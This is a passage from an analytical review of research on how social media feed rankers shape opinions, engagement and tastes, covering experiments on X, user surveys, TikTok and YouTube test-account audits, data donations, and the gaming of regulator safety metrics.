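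Other research shows that following an account can itself change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment during the 2024 US elections that used paid quizzes to encourage young adults to follow selected video creators. Those who followed progressive creators moved to the left on policy. But the quizzes gave people a reason to pay closer attention than they normally would. The researchers also chose the creators, so the experiment does not show how often ranking leads to such follows.

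Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This is weaker support than it appears because, as Cunningham points out, the largest effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party's point of view. Without that question, the overall effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change.

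### How far to trust the X result

The switch-on result comes from 1,206 people, about half of whom stayed on the chronological feed. The evidence about which accounts they followed comes from only 556, because not everyone shared their account name. Gauthier and colleagues could not monitor most participants' settings. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension found that 89% of the people who ran it were on their assigned feed. When people ignore their assignment, the two groups become more alike, which usually makes an effect look smaller.

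Dropout is a more serious threat because it can leave two groups that are no longer comparable. About 22% of participants left between the surveys, at almost the same rate in both feeds. Those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain their findings.

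A study with many outcomes will also produce some false positives by chance. One strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of three tests of political attitudes needs a P value below 0.0167. The results for views on Ukraine (0.007) and policy priorities (0.016) fall below that threshold, the second only narrowly, but the result for views on the Trump investigations (0.026) does not. The combined index avoids much of this problem by replacing many tests with one, and its P value is 0.004. We can therefore be more confident that opinion moved overall than that it moved on any particular issue.

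The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump. X could have changed its ranking since then, or during the study without the researchers knowing.

### Re-ranking posts without the platform's help

Switching between feeds changes the topics, authors and popularity of posts at once. To isolate one kind of content, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X before users saw them. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

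The extension sent each participant's feed to the researchers' server, where a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In another, with 529 people, it gave half the participants extra hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to their own politics. The feeds were left unchanged for three days, and then the treatment ran for a week in the summer of 2024.

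Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Afterwards, those shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so either effect could be very small. Still, finding effects in both directions is more convincing than finding only one. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were reduced, and more when they were increased. These emotional effects were no longer detectable after the experiment.

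Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of change in US affective polarisation. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, so this comparison describes the size of the changes but not how long they last. It is also puzzling that removing 91% of hostile posts changed warmth about as much as adding 23%. The inserted posts may have been more prominent or better suited to their readers, or the result may be due to chance.

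This browser-extension experiment found an effect on affective polarisation, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found none, but the two results are compatible. The experiment shows that concentrating or removing hostile posts can affect how people feel about political opponents, but not that X's own ranking concentrates those posts enough to do so. Participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, so people who see little politics might respond less.

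The re-ranking did not significantly change time spent on X, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts got more than other posts. This suggests that X has little incentive to favour hostile political posts over moderate ones, but a ranker that promotes political posts for engagement will promote hostile ones too.

### What creators learn to post

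None of these experiments changes what people post, because a few thousand people with a different feed are too small an audience to affect it. Both groups' feeds therefore draw on the same posts, written by people who have learned what does well under the ranking most users have.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this omission matters because ranking gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Someone with a chronological feed then reads posts written to rank well. Because this influence affects both groups, it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's.

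Suppose that 10% of posts would be angry on a platform with no ranking. Ranking leads creators to write more angry posts, raising the share to 20%, and the ranked feed favours those posts, so they make up 30% of what its users see. An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed would find a gap of 10 percentage points (30% against 20%), because those people still see the extra angry posts that ranking led creators to write. The full effect of ranking is 20 points (30% against 10%), so the experiment measures only half of it. These hypothetical figures could equally describe useful posts, since a ranker that rewarded usefulness would lead creators to write more of them.

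Clementson's article is a commentary, so it gives a reason to expect this effect but does not measure it. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as randomly chosen countries or language groups, and then track for months what their creators post. Randomly choosing individual creators would be easier, but creators copy one another, so those with the new ranking and those without it would soon become alike. Even the community-level result might be imprecise, because a platform may have few communities separate enough to compare.

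### When influence is not manipulation

The X experiment is strong evidence that a commercial feed influenced people's political opinions. People who switched ranking on also engaged more with X, but the two effects may have been largely unrelated. People may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining, and changed their opinions because some of those posts came from conservative activists. X would have an incentive to change opinions only if the change itself raised engagement, which the experiment did not test.

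In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in opinion could be a by-product of ranking posts for attention. If so, the direction would depend on which political posts were popular, and the same ranker might move people to the left in another country. Klenk's account of manipulation as indifferent influence could still count this effect as manipulation.

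Covertness is also hard to judge. Participants knew which feed they had, and an activist's posts are usually open attempts to persuade. But participants were less likely to know that the ranked feed contained fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. In the browser experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a change in ranking can influence people without their noticing.

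None of these experiments established whether people would endorse the change in their views. Researchers could add the before-and-after questions that Carroll and colleagues suggest, and show participants how their feed had differed and how people like them had changed. Surveys in which users rate ranked posts provide some evidence, but someone can be glad to have read a post and still object to how a month of similar posts has changed their opinions.

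## Surveys comparing what people click with what they want

Platforms record what users click on, and researchers can ask users whether they wanted what they were shown. If a feed tuned for engagement keeps showing posts that users say they don't want, it may be exploiting impulses they would rather not act on, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. A gap between engagement and stated preference is therefore a possible sign of manipulative optimisation, but it can also arise because the ranker wrongly infers what users want or because users misreport it.

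### What Twitter's ranking chose

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 to install a browser extension. It copied the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged both sets, mixed in random order. They said what emotions each post expressed, whether it was political and, if so, whether its author was hostile to the other side. They also answered yes, no or indifferent when asked if they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

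Because the same person judged both feeds, differences between people cannot explain the results, which Milli and colleagues set out in a supplement.

| Share of posts | Newest first | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts that expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts that were hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Political posts that users did not want | 16% | 22% |
| Political posts that users wanted | 60% | 56% |
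| All posts that users did not want | 13% | 13% |
| All posts that users wanted | 63% | 65% |

The ranked posts also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants reported this immediately after reading each post, so the effect may not have lasted. GPT-4's ratings of the same posts showed the same pattern of anger and hostility, so oversensitive readers are unlikely to explain it.

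Users rejected more of the political posts that the ranking selected, but across all posts they slightly preferred the ranked feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so engagement favoured the ranked feed much more clearly than users' ratings did. But the study recorded no clicks, so it cannot show that participants engaged with the posts they rejected.

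There is also a more innocent explanation for some of the unwanted political posts. Among left-leaning users, who made up 77% of participants, Twitter's ranking raised the share of political posts that came from the right from 8% to 16%. If these users didn't want most of the extra posts from the right, that could account for much of the six-point rise. Showing people posts from opponents they would rather avoid does not obviously exploit them. Comparing only posts from the reader's own side would help separate the two explanations.

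### Ranking posts by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then built another feed for each user from the ten posts that the user had rated highest in the same pool of about 20. They also tried a version that penalised hostility. In the table, ratings run from −1 (all unwanted) to 1 (all wanted), and anger runs from 0 to 4.

| Feed | Average rating | Average anger | Posts hostile to the other side |
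|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.51 | 0.35 | 8.5% |
| Twitter's ranking | 0.53 | 0.55 | 11.6% |
| Stated preference | 0.89 | 0.40 | 9.3% |
| Stated preference with penalty | 0.90 | 0.34 | 5.4% |

Ratings rose because the stated-preference feed chose the best-rated posts, which is bound to raise the average. A platform would have to predict ratings for posts that nobody had rated yet. The fall in anger compared with Twitter's ranking is more informative, because the feed did not select for calm. The feed was still slightly angrier than the chronological one, probably because half the pool came from Twitter's ranking. Ten posts picked at random from the pool would have scored about 0.45.

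The stated-preference feed contained fewer attacks on users' own side, but attacks on their opponents barely changed, making up 33% of political posts compared with 34% in Twitter's ranking. It also contained fewer posts from the other side, so giving people what they ask for could narrow the range of political views they see.

The penalty largely removed this problem. It took half a point off any hostile post, so a hostile post that the user wanted scored 0.5 and still ranked above one the user was indifferent to, which scored 0. The penalty therefore changed the order only of posts that a user had rated the same, which was common because users wanted nearly two-thirds of the posts. Attacks on readers' opponents fell to 17% of political posts, without lowering users' ratings.

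These results may not carry over to other platforms or other kinds of group. Milli and colleagues cite research by Amanda Agan and colleagues on race and religion, rather than politics, on Facebook. In that research, ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own group.

A more recent experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that showed fewer posts from super-posters and fewer posts likely to be toxic. According to Northwestern's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the third feed reduced toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This fits the hostility penalty result. But the researchers surveyed people weekly about their experience, so the study does not repeat Milli and colleagues' test of which posts people wanted.

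### Putting a price on self-control

Saying "no" to a post in a survey has no consequences, so economists look for answers that do. In the phone-limit experiment described earlier, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of five social apps and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, over the three weeks of payments. These participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, without payment, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, because using the apps less had weakened the habit.

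The researchers combined this result with the 22 minutes a day that people saved when they could set their own limits. If using less today also makes people want to use less tomorrow, the saving grows until use settles at a new level. The researchers estimate that it would eventually reach 48 minutes a day, and so attribute 31% of use to self-control problems. This estimate is conservative because it assumes that the limits removed those problems completely. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and offering the tool alone would probably have reduced use by less.

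Participants varied widely around the average. In a 2026 policy paper, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They value the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and note that people can overuse a product and still gain from having it. Their data date from 2020, before short videos spread across platforms.

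Neither the limits nor the 31% figure isolates the effect of ranking. A sharper test would randomly assign people a ranked or a chronological feed and offer both groups the same limits. If ranking creates the problem, people with the ranked feed should set tighter limits relative to their use.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People can also have perfect self-control and still use something they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer drew the offer, and students who demanded more than the offer would get nothing, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then asked how much students would want if others at their university had also been asked to leave, and finally how they valued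 a shutdown for all participating students.

| Average payment users wanted | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| For everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative amounts mean that users would pay for the shutdown. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would do so. The difference between the amounts for leaving alone and leaving together implies that being left out would cost the average TikTok user about $79 (55 + 24). Students who did not use TikTok were already left out, and they would pay $65 on average for the others to leave.

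Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people are glad a platform exists. But the most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out, which a chronological feed could also create. To check that students weren't just hostile to apps or confused by the questions, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about map apps, and students placed a large positive value on everyone keeping them.

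The exact shares are less certain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. The mass shutdown also never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join, and Instagram participants put its chances at only 45%. When the researchers asked a hypothetical question instead, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. TikTok was therefore less popular than Instagram in the deactivation study but more popular in the hypothetical question.

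### Collected regrets

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* describes 3,362 videos from July 2020 to May 2021, 71% of which YouTube had recommended. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is a better comparison than the 71% share, because if recommendations also accounted for 71% of viewing, people would regret recommended videos no more often than others.

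Mozilla's volunteers had joined a campaign about YouTube's recommendations, so they were not typical users. According to Mozilla's *News Byte*, 37,380 people installed the reporting tool but only 1,662, or about 4%, filed a report. Mozilla also chose not to define "regret", and accepts that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months, when people may no longer remember what they watched. Such reports are useful for finding bad recommendations to investigate, but they can't show how common those recommendations are.

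### Wants that people will not admit

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say in surveys, with some reason. A person who tells a researcher they want less celebrity gossip may just want to seem serious. If so, their clicks show what they really enjoy, and a feed based on their answers would be duller without being any closer to what they want.

Flattering answers probably do not explain the whole gap on Twitter. People trying to look civil would have rejected attacks on their opponents, but the participants in this study accepted such attacks about as readily as Twitter's ranking supplied them. Embarrassment is also a weak explanation for the phone limits, because setting a limit is an action, not a survey answer. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks. Some may have set limits to please the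 researchers, but that would not easily explain why most kept binding limits for months.

Setting a time limit on an app shows that someone wants to use it less, but not which posts they would rather avoid. To find that out, researchers could let people privately choose how much angry political content the next day's feed will contain. Because the choice is private and affects what they see, people who ask for less are probably not just trying to look good.

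Faulty memory is a smaller problem in the better studies. Allcott and colleagues took screen time from the phones themselves, a sensible choice because even people who had just been reminded of their recent use underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day. Milli and colleagues asked about posts while people were looking at them.

### When people endorse what changed them

A feed that changes people's tastes will also change their survey answers. Suppose a new user wants only 30% of the angry political posts that a feed selects for her, but after a year of reading them she wants 80%. The gap between what she gets and what she says she wants has shrunk because the feed has influenced her. Surveys are therefore better at detecting a feed that optimises a poor proxy for people's tastes than one that changes those tastes. The chronological feed is not a clean baseline either, because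 ranking also affects whom people follow, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

People may also object to influence that is fair. Someone who learns from her feed that a politician she admires took bribes may wish she had never seen the story, even though it gave her a good reason to change her mind.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance. This helps with the first problem but not the second, and it penalises changes that people later come to value.

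It is more useful to ask whether people still endorse a change once they know how it came about. The listener who came to love jazz has little reason to reconsider if she learns that a music service played her three unfamiliar records to see if she would like them, but someone who learns that a feed showed her the angriest posts because she kept replying to them might. Researchers could explain how a feed selects posts to a randomly chosen half of its users, then ask all of them whether they approve of how their views have changed. If approval is much lower among those who got the explanation, the feed's influence depended partly on users not knowing how it worked. If approval is the same in both groups, users may have had good reasons for their new views, or may have held them too long to give them up.

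## Audits from outside with test accounts and donated data

Outside auditors can record what a feed shows without relying on people to know what they want, as surveys do, or on a platform's cooperation, as the largest field experiments did. One method uses test accounts, which researchers control and which don't reflect any real person's tastes. Another is data donation, in which real users give researchers a copy of the records a platform keeps about them, but researchers have no control over what those users did.

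### Matching the accounts

The auditor first creates several accounts with the same stated age, language and location, and starts them at the same time on freshly reset devices, so that the platform has no reason to treat them differently. Some accounts then perform one chosen behaviour, such as watching cooking videos to the end, while control accounts don't. All the accounts follow the same fixed rule for everything else. Software logs every item each account receives, and a person or a language model labels the items by topic. The auditor compares the logs of the two groups, then repeats the procedure with new accounts because feeds are partly random.

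Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used test accounts to audit TikTok's mobile app on three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of one cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for a control account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

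To find out what would undo this, they needed several accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, then sent copies from new accounts. The feeds of these clones were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped it and 4.75% for clones that marked it "Not Interested", which was close to the share for an account with no history. The button therefore works, at least for a while, but users have to find it in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

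Some clones later went back to watching the topic they had been rejecting. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such a clone then received significantly more of the topic than a clone that kept rejecting it. Among clones that had rejected the topic by skipping, relapse occurred in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It was rarer among those that had used "Not Interested". But any feed that responds to viewing would show more of a topic to an account that resumed watching it. To show that TikTok had retained the old interest, the auditor would need another account that had never shown the interest and started watching the topic on the day the clone resumed. If the clone's feed filled with the topic faster, its earlier viewing would be the likely reason.

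### Following the user or running ahead

A feed that shows a keen cook more recipes is responding to the user's behaviour. It is more suspicious if a feed recommends content that the user's behaviour doesn't explain. To check whether a video app does this with politics, an auditor could set up test accounts that watch every calm political video to the end and skip every angry one within a second, along with control accounts that skip everything. Each week, the auditor would count the angry political videos among 200 recommendations per account.

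| Angry political videos per 200 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control accounts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test accounts, if the feed follows the user | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Test accounts, if the feed runs ahead | 12 | 20 | 30 |

An auditor who stopped after the first week could not tell the two possible feeds apart, because either one could have learned that the account likes politics but not yet which kind. By the third week, the feed that follows the user has responded to the skips, and its number of angry videos is almost back to the control level. The feed that runs ahead shows 26 more angry videos than the control accounts get, although the test accounts have skipped every one so far.

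The auditor would need many accounts, because one early recommendation can influence all the later ones. Two hundred videos from one account are therefore not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan and colleagues treat them as independent in their significance tests, so their repeated runs are more convincing than any single test.

Even a clear result might only mean that most people who watch calm political videos also enjoy angry ones, and that the ranker has learned this from them. The test also shows only what the feed offers. It can't reveal a change in opinions, as random assignment of real users can, because a test account that skips angry videos will keep skipping them whatever it sees.

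In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tracked real feeds in a similar way, running 68 accounts for up to 16 days. They used a language model to identify videos that matched each account's assigned topic and stance. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked those videos and skipped the rest. TikTok responded more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. On vaccines and climate change, it tended to move accounts towards neutral content, so the feed lagged behind what these users engaged with. On US politics, it reinforced the interest and drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits around the 2024 US election had found it pushing users to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the drift, in which case an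 audit's findings may become outdated as the news changes.

### AI agents with personas on X

Few people follow a rule as rigid as skipping every angry video. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model decide how test accounts responded to posts on X. They wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, using US census data and the Pew Research Center's descriptions of political types. For each post, GPT-4o read the persona and the post, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The agents never wrote posts.

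Many accounts shared each persona, and some differed in one detail that X could observe or guess (age, gender or location). Since accounts with the same persona had identical instructions, any systematic difference between their feeds should come from that detail. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but verification failures left them with 826. These ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, to 28 November and spent equal time on X's ranked and chronological feeds.

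| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |

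The averages don't show a large difference between the two political groups. Ranking raised the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning agents but had no clear effect for right-leaning ones. It promoted right-leaning posts to both groups about equally, but cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning agents.

Age, gender and location had no reliable effect on average. When Morosini and colleagues looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. X may therefore respond to these details differently for different kinds of user, but the study cannot establish which personas were affected.

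The gap between the feeds did not widen as X learned about the agents. Ranking raised the share of polarising posts by 48% on an account's first day and by 32% over the whole period. This looks more like a general tendency to promote polarising posts than a feed that becomes steadily more extreme than its users.

There is good reason to doubt that the agents behaved like people. Their instructions were to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, so that X had enough data to learn from. GPT-4o judged each post with no memory of the previous ones, so it could not keep count. The agents reacted to about 63% of posts, opening the replies to 57% and liking 6%, but followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions. Few people read the replies to over half of the posts they see. X may also have treated an agent's outraged reactions as signs of interest.

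Morosini and colleagues answer that the agents need to behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, but do not have to copy people faithfully. This is a good defence of the tests of age, gender and location, because any oddity in the agents' behaviour affects both sides of the comparison. The figures in the table are harder to defend this way because the agents' odd habits helped to train the ranked feed, as the researchers acknowledge. X had also influenced the chronological feed by suggesting accounts for the agents to follow.

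The agents also gave real posts about 14,000 likes. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), the test accounts searched and watched but never liked a post or followed an account, partly because inflated counts could affect real users.

### Replaying real histories on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made test accounts more realistic by giving them the viewing histories of real people. The histories came from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. For each of 125 selected histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's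 recommendations. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar next to the current video, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

user's part = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. On average, the result was positive for all three kinds of bot. The gap was small for people who watched mainstream channels and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Bots that had just watched a burst of far-right videos were also recommended milder videos than the real person went on to watch.

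In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from the history of a user with moderate tastes. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When bots started with 120 far-right videos instead, the homepage took longer to adjust, while the sidebar changed as quickly as before.

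This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube in early 2023 led passive viewers to ever more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about how much of a person's viewing is their own doing. Suppose three of the 30 videos in each sidebar are far-right and a viewer always clicks on one of them. All of this viewer's videos are far-right, compared with 10% for a bot that picks at random. The formula attributes the other 90 percentage points to the viewer, although YouTube recommended far-right videos every time. The viewer may also have acquired the preference from earlier recommendations, which the bots can't show because they only test how YouTube responds to a preference that already exists.

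YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the result does not rule out problems with the earlier version. The bots also watched videos for half as long as the real people had, and the panel did not cover viewing on phones.

### What donated histories add

Under European data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) built a system that helps TikTok users request their files, remove anything they want to keep private and donate the rest. The 347 donors had viewed videos 9.2 million times. The files identify each video only by a number, so the researchers had to look up the descriptions and hashtags. They found them for 4.1 million of the 4.9 million different videos; the others had been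 deleted or made private. If TikTok removed some of those for breaking its rules, the missing data would include the videos that an auditor most wants to see.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used these files to estimate how much of a feed draws on what TikTok knows about the user. They took the first 1,000 videos of each of 220 donors. A video counted as personalised if it had a suitable link to the donor's past activity, such as sharing a hashtag with a recent video the donor had liked or watched to the end. Slightly more than half of the videos were personalised by this rule, but some links arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between donors, about 20% still qualified. They concluded that TikTok was using known interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations. The share stayed fairly stable after the first 100 videos, so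 these feeds did not become steadily narrower by this measure.

The quarter of donors with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. But their rule already makes this result likely, because each like gives later videos another chance to count as personalised. An earlier study by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman provides better support. They varied these behaviours on test accounts and also found that following had the largest effect and liking the second largest.

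Donated files can show that someone watched more and more fitness videos over a year, but not whether TikTok created the interest or responded to it. The files don't record which videos TikTok held back or how the person's interests would have developed without the app. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that existing work had not linked users' development over time to their recommendations. Researchers could get better evidence by asking donors every few months what they want to see and checking whether their answers or their recommendations changed first. If the recommendations changed first, that would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that TikTok created the interest, since TikTok might detect a new interest from someone's viewing before they would mention it in a survey.

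### How hard it is to leave a category

If a recommender gains from predictable users, it may make their tastes harder to change. Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed a measure of this called Barrier-to-Exit, and Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon's book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each period, the reader gets a score for each category:

score = sum over the books rated of (relevance to the category × stars given)

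A reader has left a category when this score falls from more than two standard deviations above the reader's recent average to more than two below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between. Suppose these two limits are 20 and 5 for thrillers, and a reader's scores are 22, 15, 12, 9 and 4. The barrier is 15 + 12 + 9 = 36. For a reader who goes from 22 to 12 to 4, it is 12. In practice, the limits move as the reader's ratings change.

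Rystrøm found that about 50,000 of roughly 15 million readers had left a category in this sense. With the number of ratings held constant, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over two decades.

The trend could have causes other than Amazon's recommendations. With the same number of ratings, the barrier rises if readers keep rating books from the category they are leaving, as we would expect if Amazon kept recommending them. But it also rises if readers become more generous, and would be 10% higher if everybody gave 10% more stars. The data contain no recommendations, and most purchases and browsing leave no rating. The measure also omits readers who never left a category, including any whom a recommender had trapped completely. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun" and suggests test accounts as one way to investigate further. Kaplan and colleagues' clones come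 close to such a test, because they measure how the feed responds when an account tries to leave a topic.

### When the platform chooses how to be measured

The methods described so far assume that the platform does not adapt to the audit. This assumption becomes less safe once a regulator turns a measurement into a target. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines when such a metric still limits how much harmful content people see.

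In one model, an auditor's software scores each item from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the platform passes if the average score of what it shows is below a published limit. The same harmful post can exist in several versions, with different captions, thumbnails or wording. If the software gives two versions different scores, the platform can improve its result by showing the lower-scoring one, without reducing the harm users see.

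To fix this, Burnat and Davidson propose publishing a list of which versions count as equivalent and giving each version the highest score in its group, which they call the semantic envelope. They prove that this is the smallest increase in scores that treats all equivalent versions alike without lowering any version's score. They tested it on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item had an obvious version scoring at least 0.85 and a disguised one scoring 0.15 or less. The platform picked whatever mix earned it the most while passing the audit.

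| Scoring method | Limit | Measured score | Harmful share of what users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Highest in the group | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Each version separately | 0.20 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Highest in the group | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.4% |

With separate scoring, the platform could show only disguised harmful posts and still pass. In 500 randomly generated catalogues with a limit of 0.20, the average harmful share was 100% with separate scoring and 11.6% with the repair. The share was 26.6% when the repair used each group's average score instead of its highest.

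The repaired metric also comes with a guarantee that holds whatever mix the platform chooses:

harmful share ≤ measured score / α + η

To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. In the example, α is 0.85, so a measured score of 0.20 guarantees that at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5% of what users see is harmful. The term η allows for mistakes in grouping and labelling and is zero here. If the software misses every version of some harmful post, scoring none above 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20 / 0.05 = 400%, which guarantees nothing.

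Labelling errors are just as serious. An auditor might find that human reviewers agree with 98% of the labels and set η at 2%. But the platform could fill its feed with the few harmful posts that the auditor had labelled safe. The auditor therefore has to set η for the worst mix the platform could choose, which may mean checking each version. The model also excludes disguises that are not on the published list, and Burnat and Davidson tested it only on synthetic data.

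Even a perfect score of this kind would measure only exposure to content that somebody has labelled harmful, so a feed that made people angrier with posts that are each acceptable could easily pass. A platform could also pass by recognising test accounts and giving them a milder feed, because the guarantee covers only what the auditor sees. To check for this, auditors could have test accounts replay the histories of consenting data donors, then compare the recommendations that follow with those the donors receive over the same days. If the test accounts' feeds were consistently milder, auditors would have reason to distrust other results from those accounts.

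## Design features, internal documents and published code

Test accounts record how a feed responds to an outsider posing as a user. Other evidence comes from the companies themselves, including the features they built, internal messages and research that courts and leaks have made public, and part of X's ranking software. This material can show what a company wanted to increase and what its staff knew, but it seldom measures the effect on users.

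### Features that hold attention

Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the end of the page, so users have no natural point at which to decide whether to continue. Most of the evidence that it changes behaviour is indirect, because outsiders cannot easily give half of a platform's users numbered pages. In their phone-limit experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that people overuse social apps, but those apps have many other features that might be responsible. Infinite scroll also has the innocent purpose of saving users from tapping "next" after every ten posts. Photo albums on phones scroll in much the same way, although their makers gain little from longer viewing.

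With autoplay, people have to act to stop watching, but not to continue. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 76 US Netflix users. Those who switched autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study was small, and participants knew what had changed, which may have affected how much they watched. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good, and someone halfway through a series usually does want the next episode.

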